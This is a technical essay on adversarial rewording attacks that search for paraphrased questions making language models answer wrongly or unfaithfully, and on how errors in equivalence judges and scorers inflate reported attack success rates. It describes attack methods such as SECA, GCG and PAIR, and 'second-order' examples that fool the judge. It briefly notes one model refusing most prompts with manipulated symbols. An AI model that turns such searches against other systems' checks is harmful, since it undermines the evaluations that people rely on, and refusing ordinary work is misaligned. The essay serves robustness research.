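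Some drift in meaning is still visible even though the checker always compares a rewording with x₀, which should stop small changes from adding up from round to round. One published series of candidates starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?". "Wild" became "ancient" and then "historical", which are different properties. Liang and colleagues give the checker the correct answer to make checking easier, but this may make it more likely to accept a rewording whenever the answer stays the same.

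### What thirty trials measure

Liang and colleagues tested seven models on 347 questions across 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They used only questions for which every target model gave the correct option the highest probability. They sampled 30 responses to each reworded question at temperature 1. The attack succeeded if at least one response chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 classified as false or unfaithful to the question. As a baseline, they asked each original question 30 times and applied the same standard.

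SECA's rewordings raised the success rate from 48.2% with the original questions to 80.3% on Llama-3-3B, from 63.5% to 81.2% on Llama-3-8B, and from 10.2% to 36.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B. These figures come from a comparison with GCG that, according to an appendix, used a smaller sample of 218 questions. GCG did worse than the original questions, with a success rate of 6.3% on Llama-3-3B. It began by adding gibberish to the question, which made the chosen wrong answer less likely, and its later changes never fully reversed that drop. Beating GCG is therefore weak evidence for SECA, and the original questions are the better comparison.

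The Llama models have a high baseline because of the 30 trials. If a model gives a bad answer with probability p, at least one of 30 responses will be bad with probability 1 − (1 − p)³⁰. This is 45% for p = 0.02 and 79% for p = 0.05. A rewording that raises the error rate from 2% to 5% would account for most of the rise in Llama-3-3B, yet few users would notice the higher error rate.

The paper also gives single-response results for each subject. The table averages these, weighting the 16 subjects equally, so its 30-trial figures differ slightly from those above.

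| Attack success, % | Original, 30 trials | SECA, 30 trials | Original, 1 trial | SECA, 1 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 47 | 81 | 4 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 | 33 | under 1 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 28 | under 1 | 18 |

On a single trial, SECA's rewordings made Llama-3-3B fail about five times as often as the original questions did. It failed many questions only occasionally, since its failure rate for one trial was less than a third of its rate for 30. GPT-4o mini failed on fewer questions but more consistently, with a one-trial rate nearly two-thirds of its 30-trial rate. The rewordings raised the log probability of the wrong option by an average of about 2 for Llama-3-3B, which multiplies the probability by roughly 7, and by about 8 for GPT-4o mini, which multiplies it by several thousand. A model that is almost certain of its answer can therefore still give a different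 one when the question is reworded.

These results largely avoid the bias from picking the worst of many noisy scores. SECA chooses rewordings using probabilities, which vary little from run to run, and Liang and colleagues then sampled new responses to measure success. The reported count of zero equivalence errors is less informative, because it comes from the same checker that filtered the rewordings, and human annotators rejected some that it accepted.

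SECA's successful rewordings tended to be longer than the originals and use a wider vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra length and vocabulary obscure the point of the question. This explanation remains a guess because the search did not test length separately from other changes.

### A cheap filter and a strict final test

Sharma and colleagues test whether a model stays faithful to a supplied document. Their search can reword the question but not change the document. They used three collections: company filings (FailSafeQA), passages on general subjects (ANAH-v2), and passages that deliberately contradict common knowledge (FaithEval). On FaithEval, a model has to follow the false passage to be scored as faithful.

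Their word-level searches filtered candidates by cosine similarity, which takes little compute, and ran the two-way entailment test only at the end. To choose the filter's threshold, they ran GCG against Gemma 3 1B at six values. With thresholds from 0.75 to 0.90, the search appeared to succeed on every question, but at most 14% of these successes passed the entailment test. At 0.99, it appeared to succeed on 80% of questions, and a quarter of those successes passed, so the final success rate was 20%.

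Sharma and colleagues chose 0.99 for this reason, but the evidence is weak. The final success rates at the six thresholds were 7%, 14%, 7%, 0%, 7% and 20%, which fit samples of about 15 questions. The best threshold therefore had about three successes, and the others had two or fewer. The experiment does establish that a loose filter can fill the search with candidates that the final test will reject.

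The study reports two measures of success. Adversarial accuracy is

(questions with a faithful answer to an equivalent rewording) / (all questions),

and attack success rate is

(originally faithful answers that became unfaithful under an equivalent rewording) / (originally faithful answers).

If a rewording changes a question's meaning, adversarial accuracy counts it against the model whatever the model answers, but the attack success rate does not count it as a success. Suppose a model answers 40 of 50 questions faithfully. For 10 of those 40, the search finds equivalent rewordings that make the model fail, and for another 10 it produces rewordings that change the meaning. If the model still answers the remaining 20 faithfully and still fails the 10 it failed originally, its accuracy falls from 80% to 40% (20 of 50), while the attack success rate is 25% (10 of 40).

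Sharma and colleagues adapted SECA for commercial models, whose parameters were unavailable, by using a judge's score instead of probabilities. The table gives accuracy before and after this attack, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.94 to 0.72 (25%) | 1.00 to 0.76 (24%) | 0.72 to 0.22 (70%) |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.96 to 0.82 (16%) | 1.00 to 0.90 (10%) | 0.92 to 0.38 (57%) |
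| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.00 to 0.84 (16%) | 1.00 to 0.86 (14%) | 0.86 to 0.48 (47%) |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 0.98 to 0.46 (51%) | 1.00 to 0.60 (40%) | 0.82 to 0.36 (57%) |

GPT-5 mini lost the largest share of its starting accuracy, falling from 0.72 to 0.22 on FaithEval. The difference between the two measures matters little here. If equivalent rewordings made 70.3% of its originally faithful answers unfaithful, its accuracy would fall to about 0.72 × 0.297 = 0.21, close to the reported 0.22. Rejected rewordings therefore can't explain much of the fall unless gains on other questions offset them.

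Sharma and colleagues give the sample size as 100 examples per dataset, but all 45 accuracies for the five commercial models are even-numbered percentages. This would always happen with 50 examples and would be very unlikely with 100. With 50 examples, an accuracy of 0.72 has a standard error of about 6 points, so GPT-5 mini's fall is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between models could be.

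Some successful rewordings look ordinary. A passage about the 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea, mentions the fault that experts first suspected. MiniMax M2.1 named the fault when asked for the "initial suspected cause", but replied that it was unable to answer when asked for the "leading theory for what triggered" the earthquake. Other published examples are less convincing. In one, GCG changed a question about the "total number of shares of common stock" to one about the "total number per share", which no longer makes sense.

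The goal of the search also affects which failures it finds. Several of the methods that use gradients or probabilities looked for wordings that made "Unable to answer" more likely. The model abstained or hedged in 56% of the failures found by the version of SECA that did this, compared with 23% for the version that used only responses and a judge. Faulty reasoning was the most common problem in the latter. For a tester who cares about false answers, the total number of failures from a search aimed at refusals can therefore mislead, because it includes many cases where the model abstained or hedged.

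SECA usually found more failures than PAIR on the commercial models, but it was allowed up to about 450 rewordings per question, compared with 50 for PAIR. On ANAH-v2, PAIR still did better against GPT-5 chat, with a rate of 24% compared with SECA's 10%. Neither rate is an upper limit on the failures that can be found, since running both methods would find at least as many as the better one alone.

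Sharma and colleagues relied on greedy decoding to rule out chance, rather than asking the original questions repeatedly, as Liang and colleagues did. Sharma and colleagues also used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to guide the response-only searches and to score the results, so a search can succeed by finding responses that this model wrongly marks as unfaithful.

### Reasoning models and later models

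Both studies left reasoning models for later work. SECA's score depends on knowing where the answer will appear, and a model that reasons first may write any number of tokens before answering. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on smaller models because larger ones require more compute.

A search that uses only responses doesn't have to locate the answer. Yu and colleagues used their trained proposer on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They started from questions each model had answered correctly, and counted a failure only if their judge accepted the rewording.

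| Originally correct answers lost, % | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one rewording | 9.9 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5, at least one of five | 26.0 | 17.6 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one rewording | 38.1 | 49.8 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, at least one of five | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.2 |

GPT-5 was much more stable than DeepSeek-R1, but five attempts still changed a quarter of its correct answers on SimpleQuestions. The failures cluster on certain questions. If every rewording had an independent 9.9% chance of making GPT-5 fail, at least one of five would succeed on 41% of questions, but the observed rate was 26%. For DeepSeek-R1, the same calculation predicts 91%, but the observed rate was 50%. Some questions are probably near the limit of what the model knows, so almost any rewording can change the answer. The rates also include any failures that would have occurred if Yu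 and colleagues had asked the original question again.

Other studies have tested newer models with fixed changes rather than a search. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to competition mathematics problems, such as writing the text vertically. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, largely because the model refused most prompts with manipulated symbols. The small losses for the first two models are encouraging because these transformations are much stranger than a rewording. However, testing a fixed set of changes can't reveal the worst case.

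Even without a search, testing a model on paired questions can reveal changes that don't show up in average accuracy. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models pairs of logically equivalent questions. GPT-5 mini got 70.0% of the originals and 72.0% of their equivalents right, but got both right in only 54.6% of pairs. It got only the original right in about 15% of pairs and only the equivalent right in about 17%. The larger GPT-5 got both right in 83.6% of pairs.

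It is unclear whether reasoning before answering makes a model more robust. Faghih and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B, described earlier, suggest that it helps with paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning improved robustness, but their edits lowered the quality of the reasoning, and poorer reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points with reasoning switched on, the largest drop among the commercial systems tested, although its accuracy on clean text was nearly the same with reasoning on or off. That test used 100 examples. Typing errors can also corrupt a number or name that the model then copies through many steps, whereas a faithful paraphrase should keep names and numbers intact.

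None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The studies on GPT-5.4 did not search for the most harmful wording, so their results are better read as lower limits on what a search might find.

### Narrowing a failure to a close pair

A search often returns a rewording that differs from the original in several ways, only some of which matter. The tester can narrow it down by undoing the differences one at a time:

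1. List the separate differences between the original and the failing rewording.
2. Undo one difference, changing as little else as grammar allows.
3. If the new question still fails and the judge accepts it, keep it in place of the old one. If it passes, put the difference back.
4. Stop when undoing any single remaining difference restores the right answer.

Here is how this might go for the algebra question, with invented results.

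| Question | Correct out of 20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | 20 | original |
| If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 4 | failure found by the search |
| What is p if doubling the value of p results in 24? | 5 | still fails, so keep it |
| What is the value of p if doubling p results in 24? | 18 | passes, so put the difference back |
| What is p if 24 = 2p? | 19 | passes, so put the difference back |

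The third and fourth questions now form a close pair on either side of the edge. They contain the same words in a slightly different order, which points to word order as the cause and is more specific than saying the model "fails on rewordings". With k differences, the procedure needs at most k(k + 1)/2 tests, or six for three differences. The tester should then confirm the pair on fresh samples, because narrowing can pick out a pair whose results differed only by chance.

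Bisection may be faster, but it needs a midpoint to test, and there may be no grammatical question halfway between two wordings, or only one with a different meaning. The tester arranges the changes in a sequence from x₀, which passes, to xₙ, which fails. They test the middle question and keep whichever half has one end that passes and one that fails, then repeat. Eight steps take only three tests. With images, a tester can always make a midpoint by blending the two pictures.

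Bisection also gives a misleading picture if the behaviour changes more than once along the way. Suppose the nine questions from x₀ to x₈ have these results:

right, right, **wrong**, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong.

The model answers the middle question, x₄, correctly, so the tester moves to the second half. There the model gets x₆ wrong and x₅ right, so bisection finds an edge between x₅ and x₆. This edge is real, but the model also fails at x₂, much closer to the original, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the first five changes are safe. Applying the same changes in another order would produce different intermediate questions and perhaps a different edge.

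We can reasonably expect such reversals because Faghih and colleagues found that equivalent wordings of many questions produced both right and wrong answers, although they did not arrange the wordings by distance.

Chance errors can also lead the search into a half where both ends actually behave the same. If each tested question gives the expected result only 90% of the time, the probability of at least one misleading result in three tests is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. Taking the majority of five responses at each step reduces this to about 2.5%.

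SECA's records allow a limited form of bisection. The best score rises from round to round by design, so the probability of the wrong option crosses any given level only once along the series of best rewordings. A tester can use bisection to find that crossing quickly. But successive rewordings in the series may differ greatly, because the later one may descend from a different candidate. The series also leaves out the rewordings that the search discarded.

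### Asking the model where its edge is

Asking the target model which change would alter its answer would take much less work than searching for one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this on prediction questions built from tables, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns over $50,000. The edits in their tests change the facts of the question, so they involve a different kind of edge than rewordings do. However, the researchers could try every combination of values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per dataset, so they knew the nearest input that changed each model's answer.

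They asked seven models to edit an input so that their prediction would change, then tested the edited input in a new conversation. If d measures distance between inputs, the excess distance of an edit x′ is

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x* is the nearest input that changes the prediction. Distances run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full width of the dataset.

Without further instructions, the models usually changed far too much. All of o3's edits worked, but they overshot by an average of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three datasets. When asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of edits made the smallest change that would work.

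When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible edit, the models' edits were usually too small to change the prediction. On the income data, the average share that changed it fell from 97% to 36%. Exact matches rose to 14.9% on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. Reasoning models had no clear advantage.

These failures might have come from an unstable boundary, so the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B the income questions with 50 differently worded prompts. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow band near the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that originally failed also failed under all 50 prompts. Most of the errors were therefore in the model's account of its behaviour. The narrow band also suggests bisection can work reasonably well for a numeric input such as age, if the prediction changes only once as the input rises.

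Newer models still have this problem. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models nine kinds of questions about their own behaviour, including whether a given edit would change their answer. Raw accuracy can mislead, because if only 5% of edits change a model's answers, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple predictor that ignores the particular example. The resulting scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than that predictor. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score, 0.147.

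In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a mathematics problem. When a short misleading statement was added, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the statement would not change their answers. Training on such questions improved the predictions of three open-weight models, but a model did not consistently predict its own behaviour better than another model did. The improvement may therefore come from general knowledge about how language models behave.

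A model's suggestions can still serve as candidates if the tester runs each one. Zeng and colleagues did much the same to build their training data. A second language model proposed an edit to a prompt, and they ran the target model on both versions. The second model's first edit often missed the target's boundary, so they sent failed proposals back for revision.

### Searching for the best wording

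The same methods can also search for a wording that gets the right answer from a model that usually gets the question wrong. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, used this search to measure what models know. They divided facts into those a model gets right in every wording, those it gets right in only some wordings, and those it gets right in none. They counted a model as right when it gave the correct answer a probability above a threshold of at least 0.5.

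To find a good wording X for an original question Q with answer A, they minimise

L(X, A) + λ₁R(X, Q) + λ₂δ(X).

L is low when the model is likely to produce the right answer. R is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two questions, used as a proxy for a change of meaning. The search uses gradients to adjust the token embeddings. An adjusted embedding may not match any real token, so δ penalises its distance from the nearest ones. When an embedding comes close enough to a real token, the method replaces it with that token.

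This search could succeed simply by finding a wording that leads the model to the answer. As a control, Yin and colleagues also searched for wordings that make models state false facts. The table gives the share of facts for which each approach succeeded.

| | One wording | Any of the supplied wordings | Searched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, true facts | 23.7% | 50.0% | 69.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, false facts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
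| GPT-2, true facts | 4.0% | 13.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-2, false facts | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

With the search, LLaMA 2 stated nearly three times as many of the true facts as it did with a single wording, but it still rarely stated false ones. The method is therefore unlikely to be able to force arbitrary answers. The false facts are an imperfect control, because a hint in the new wording may help a model more with a true fact it has partly learned than with a false one it has never seen.

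The search also enforces meaning less strictly than SECA. R is a penalty added to the total, so a large enough gain in the probability of the right answer can outweigh a change of meaning, whereas SECA rejects any rewording that fails its meaning check, however well it scores. The search also needs the right answer in advance, so it can measure what a model is able to produce but can't help a user who doesn't know the answer. The self-paraphrasing test by Faghih and colleagues, described earlier, works without the answer, but the extra correct answers it produced often came with many more wrong ones.

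## Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge that rarely errs on ordinary pairs of questions can still be wrong about a large share of the failures that a search finds. The search keeps a rewording only if the judge accepts it as faithful and the target model's answer changes. A good model seldom changes its answer when the rewording is faithful, but usually does when the rewording asks a different question, because the right answer is then different. The search therefore counts most of the unfaithful rewordings that the judge accepts as failures of the model.

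Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate rewordings, 1,000 of which change the meaning. The judge accepts every faithful rewording and 2% of the altered ones. The target model gets 0.5% of the faithful rewordings wrong, and it gives a new answer whenever the meaning has changed.

| | Faithful rewordings | Altered meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Admitted by the judge | 9,000 | 20 |
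| Admitted, and the answer changes | 45 | 20 |

Only 0.2% of the admitted pairs are false equivalences, so a random sample of a hundred would probably contain none. But false equivalences make up 20 of the 65 successes, or 31%. If the model improves until it fails on only 0.1% of faithful rewordings, the successes fall to 29, and 69% of those are false. A more robust model therefore needs a more accurate judge, and the judge's error rate among one model's failures may be far lower than its error rate among a better model's.

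### How a perfectly robust model can appear to fail

Attack success rates count questions, and a single admitted failure is enough to count a question as a success for the attack. Imagine a model that answers every question correctly, however it is worded. For each question, the search tries 50 candidates whose meaning has changed, and the model's answer rightly changes with it. If the judge wrongly admits each candidate with an independent probability of 2%, the share of questions with at least one apparent failure is

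1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The tester would report an attack success rate of 64% for a model that never made a mistake. With 10 altered candidates per question, the figure would be 18%, and with 270, the most that SECA tries, it would be over 99%. A longer search can therefore look more powerful just because it finds more of the judge's mistakes.

To keep the false success rate below 5% with 50 altered candidates, the judge must wrongly admit no more than about 0.1% of them. Showing with 95% confidence that a judge is that accurate would take about 3,000 altered pairs, all correctly rejected. Few tests of judges are close to that size.

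The example is harsher than most real searches in one respect, because many real candidates are faithful, which leaves fewer altered ones per question. The judge's errors also tend to cluster. If it wrongly accepts 10% of altered candidates for a fifth of the questions and none for the rest, its average error rate is still 2%, but the apparent success rate is 20%. But a search that builds on its earlier results can make things worse, because once it finds a kind of change that the judge overlooks, it can keep producing it.

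### Second-order adversarial examples

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) names two kinds of adversarial example. A *first-order* example is a perturbation that the judge correctly accepts and that fools the target model. A *second-order* example fools the judge, whether or not it also fools the target model.

His main example uses a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", the classifier predicts with 99.8% confidence that "Two men are sitting down" follows. An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier now predicts a contradiction with 99.9% confidence. The new prediction is right, but the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a typical similarity threshold would have recorded it as a mistake by the classifier.

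To compare judges, Morris ran two attacks with each. One replaced words with synonyms until a classifier changed its label, while keeping the judge's similarity score above a threshold. The other ignored the classifier, replaced at least three words with their antonyms, and succeeded if the score was still above the threshold. He repeated both attacks at many thresholds and plotted the success rate of the first against that of the second. The area under this curve, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is large if the judge accepts many synonym attacks at thresholds where it accepts few antonym attacks.

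The judges were the Universal Sentence Encoder and BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using embeddings that depend on context. Across nine classifiers, with 100 examples per attack, the encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59. The encoder did better on all nine, though by less than 0.02 on two.

BERTScore had looked better than the encoder on similar fixed pairs. When Morris replaced some of the words in sentences with synonyms or antonyms, BERTScore separated the two groups better, with an area under the curve of 0.71 against the encoder's 0.64. It also did better on the scrambled sentences in PAWS. The ranking reversed when an attack searched for weaknesses. Morris suggests that this is because BERTScore is better at detecting changes of one or two words, while the attack had to change at least three. Testing judges on fixed pairs before use can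 rule out poor ones, but it can't guarantee that the best one in the test will also do best against an attack.

The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack at comparable settings, and Morris inferred from this that most adversarial examples in the literature were first-order. That inference is weak because the experiment did not check whether the synonyms preserved meaning, and Chiang and Lee later found that most of the swaps in another WordNet-based attack used the wrong sense of the word. The antonym attack also had a harder task, since it had to make three changes, while turning "men" into "women" takes only one.

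A second-order example inflates the success rate only if it also changes the target's answer. In one film review, the antonym attack turned "may please those who love" into "may displease those who hate". The judge wrongly gave the two versions a similarity of 0.92, but the review was still negative and the classifier still labelled it negative. A search for inputs that change the classifier's label would have discarded that rewording.

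These experiments used models from 2018 and 2019. Language models now do much of the judging, and the same definitions apply to them. People who have checked these models' verdicts have found many errors.

### Human audits of two judges

Two of the studies described earlier compared their equivalence judges with human annotators. In the table, precision is the share of pairs accepted by the judge that the annotator also accepted. Recall is the share of pairs accepted by the annotator that the judge also accepted. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance.

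| Judge and annotator | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECA's checker, annotator A | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| SECA's checker, annotator B | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.629 |
| Sharma and colleagues' judge, annotator 1 | 0.815 | 0.880 | 0.680 |
| Sharma and colleagues' judge, annotator 2 | 0.893 | 0.806 | 0.639 |

The two judges have similar kappas but make different kinds of mistake. SECA's checker never rejected a pair that an annotator accepted, so all its errors were false equivalences. The other judge both added false successes and removed genuine ones. A tester therefore cannot tell from kappa alone whether a success rate is too high or too low.

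Liang and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendices, how many pairs the annotators saw or how the pairs were chosen. The smallest sample that fits all their figures is 52 pairs. With that sample, the checker would have accepted 31 pairs, of which annotator A would have accepted 24 and annotator B 21. The checker would therefore have accepted 7 of the 28 pairs that A rejected (25%) and 10 of the 31 that B rejected (32%). Both error rates are far above the 2% in the example of the perfectly robust model.

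Sharma and colleagues describe their audit as 150 random examples from different models, attacks and datasets. The second annotator's figures for equivalence fit a sample of 51 pairs but not one of 150, so this part of the audit may have covered fewer examples. The two annotators agreed on equivalence with a kappa of only 0.634, which is about as well as the judge agreed with each of them. Some of the disputed pairs are therefore probably unclear cases rather than errors by the judge.

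Several of the attacks this study published as successes show how the disputes arise. One changed "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" to "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?" The quoted part of the filing lists types of competitor, such as venture debt funds and investment banks, but names no companies. The model replied that it could not answer, which is a fairly reasonable response to the new question.

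Another example is harder to defend because the rewording changed the subject from a disease to an organism. The original question described a disease of Tasmanian devils, and the model had to give the best description of it. In the reworded version, it had to give the biological classification that best fits "an organism that spreads through physical contact" and causes tumours. MiniMax M2.1 answered that it was a transmissible cancer, and the test counted this as a failure.

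### Why SECA's equivalence error is close to zero

SECA reports an equivalence error of 0.00 on all three models in its comparison with GCG, even though the two annotators in the audit rejected 23% and 32% of the pairs its checker had accepted. The error is 0 if the checker accepts the final rewording and 1 if it rejects it. But the same checker had already filtered the rewordings during the search. The error can only be above zero if the checker gives a different result when run again, so it mostly measures the checker's consistency.

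The comparison with GCG is unfair for the same reason. GCG's equivalence errors were between 0.96 and 0.98, but its search never had to satisfy the checker. GCG produced a lot of gibberish, so a fair judge would probably still have scored SECA better, though perhaps by less.

The study's measure of fluency is more informative. Liang and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned to each rewording. GPT-2 played no part in the search, so SECA's rewordings could have scored badly, but they scored about as well as the original questions.

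### Correcting a success rate

If a tester knows what share of the successes are faithful, the correction is simple:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision.

SECA reported a success rate of 36.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Multiplying this by the two precisions gives 0.369 × 0.774 ≈ 29% and 0.369 × 0.677 ≈ 25%. The original questions had a success rate of 10.2% under the same 30 trials, which needs no correction for meaning because nobody had reworded them. On this estimate, rewording raised the success rate by about 15 to 18 percentage points, compared with 27 before the correction.

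The correction is valid only if the audited pairs resemble the successful attacks, and there is reason to doubt that they do. The checker's accuracy in the audit differed from its precision, so the audit must have included pairs that the checker rejected. SECA returns only rewordings that the checker accepted, so the rejected pairs came from an earlier stage of the search or from somewhere else.

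This matters because precision depends on how many of the pairs were faithful before the judge saw them. If a share π of them were faithful, and the judge accepts all of those and a share f of the rest, then

precision = π / (π + f(1 − π)).

The next table keeps the checker's error rate at f = 25%, the figure from annotator A, and varies only π.

| Faithful before the check (π) | Precision | Corrected success rate |
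|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 36% |
| 46%, as in the audit | 77% | 29% |
| 20% | 50% | 18% |

SECA's proposer may well produce mostly faithful rewordings, which would favour the top row. But the checker evaluates only the candidates that raise the probability of the wrong answer, and altered questions are likely overrepresented among those. Only an audit of the successes could show which row is closest.

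The simple correction also counts every question with a false success as one the attack failed to break. This may overstate the model's robustness, because the search returned only its highest-scoring candidate, and a lower-scoring one that preserved the question's meaning might also have worked. Repeating the search with the bad candidate excluded would test this.

When a judge also rejects faithful pairs, the tester can divide by recall to estimate how many genuine successes it removed:

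corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision / recall.

For Sharma and colleagues' result of 70% for GPT-5 mini on the deliberately false documents, the formula gives 65% with the first annotator's figures and 78% with the second's, so the reported rate could be too high or too low. The formula is only approximate for this attack, because the search had its own equivalence check, and a search that loses one faithful candidate can often find another.

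### When every wording has to be right

False equivalences do even more damage to the every-wording score, where one is enough to fail a question. If 4% of paraphrases have changed in meaning, and the errors are independent, the chance that a set of ten contains at least one is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34.

A third of the questions would then have at least one paraphrase that changes the meaning. Suppose a model answers 94% of the original questions correctly and its answers don't depend on wording. If it is marked wrong on every altered paraphrase, its every-wording score would be about 62%.

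Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more thoroughly than either of the attack studies. In the human check described earlier, annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 98.0% of the 232 pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% of 460 from SimpleQA, 94.6% of 180 from MATH-500 and 92.4% of 380 from GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues treat these figures as evidence about the paraphrases that the filter kept. If they are right, between 2% and 8% of the kept paraphrases were bad.

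Even that level of quality is a problem for GSM8K, the school-level word problems, because each question had an average of 8.4 paraphrases. If 7.6% of the paraphrases were bad and the errors were independent, about half the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. That could more than account for the fall in GPT-4.1's score, from 94.0% of questions answered correctly in the original wording to 70.0% answered correctly in every wording (the lower of the two values in the paper).

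However, if every bad paraphrase had caused a wrong answer, GPT-4.1's score would have been no higher than about 48%. Since it was at least 70%, either the bad paraphrases cluster on a smaller number of questions or many of them don't change the answer. For example, changing a detail in the story of a word problem may not affect the arithmetic. So bad paraphrases could explain much of the drop, but we don't know how much of it they do explain.

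Faghih and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating their GSM8K analysis with only the paraphrases that a second language model also accepted. Adding GPT-5 reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 7.3, and adding GPT-5.4 mini reduced it to 4.4. Agreement with people rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. At that level, between 10% and 16% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase, again assuming independence.

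The table gives the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording differed from the majority verdict across paraphrases.

| Mismatch on GSM8K, % | Original filter | With GPT-5.4 mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.7 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.7 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

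Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is, and this is true of the general pattern. Individual answers still changed much more often than average accuracy did, and the gap between the at-least-one and every-wording scores remained substantial. The weaker models were about as unstable as before.

For the strongest models, though, the filter made the effect much smaller. GPT-4.1 mini's mismatch rate roughly halved when GPT-5 checked the paraphrases, and GPT-4.1's fell by more than a third. This fits the example at the start of this section, because when a model makes few mistakes of its own, bad paraphrases cause a larger share of its apparent failures. Some of the reduction could have other causes, such as a change in which questions had enough paraphrases left to count.

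### Errors in scoring the response

A search can exploit mistakes in scoring the target's responses in the same way. If a scorer wrongly marks 1% of good responses as failures, and the tester counts a question as broken when any of its 30 responses is marked as a failure, 26% of questions will appear broken even if every response was good (1 − 0.99³⁰). Scorers may also do worse on responses to adversarial inputs than they did in validation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language models that label responses as harmful or harmless, and found that models that scored well on ordinary data did not reliably do so on responses to adversarial inputs.

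SECA counts a success only when the target model chooses a wrong option and also gives a bad explanation. A program can check the option without any judgment, so the language model that judges the explanation can't turn a correct choice into a success. In the human audit, the judge's precision and recall were both 0.90 against one annotator. Because these are equal, the judge wrongly flagged about as many explanations as it missed. These errors would roughly cancel out in an average, but not necessarily in a best-of-30 score.

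For free-form answers, Sharma and colleagues had to rely on a language model alone. Their scorer flagged all the responses that the first annotator judged unfaithful and 94% of those that the second did. But its precision was only 0.750 against the first annotator and 0.868 against the second, so a quarter of the responses it flagged were acceptable according to the first annotator.

A reported success is genuine only if the scorer and the equivalence judge were both right. If their mistakes are independent, 0.815 × 0.750 ≈ 61% of reported successes are genuine by the first annotator's figures, and 0.893 × 0.868 ≈ 78% by the second's. After also dividing by both recalls, GPT-5 mini's 70% becomes 49% by the first annotator's figures and 72% by the second's. GPT-5 mini fails often on either estimate, but the gap between the estimates is at least as large as most of the differences between the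 commercial models on that dataset.

The scorer was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was also one of the targets, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether it favoured its own responses. They compared F1, an average of precision and recall, for Gemini's and GPT-5 nano's responses and found similar values. Precision differed more. It was 0.905 for Gemini's responses and 0.727 for GPT-5 nano's by the second annotator's verdicts, so more of the failures attributed to GPT-5 nano may have been false. But the first annotator's figures were much closer, at 0.762 and 0.722, and the samples were probably small.

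Requiring several graders to agree reduces errors but can remove the most informative cases. Borderline answers are the most likely to divide graders, and they may also be the most likely to change with the wording. Faghih and colleagues required this agreement, and their TruthfulQA results cover 226 to 419 of the 511 questions, depending on the model, probably in part because the graders disagreed.

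### Reducing the error

The tester can give each final rewording to a second judge that wasn't used in the search. In the earlier example, the first judge's mistakes produced a false success on 64% of questions. If the second judge wrongly accepts 10% of those, the false success rate falls to about 6%. But if the two judges tend to make the same mistakes and the second accepts half of the false successes, the rate falls only to 32%. A different kind of judge is therefore better than the same model with a different prompt.

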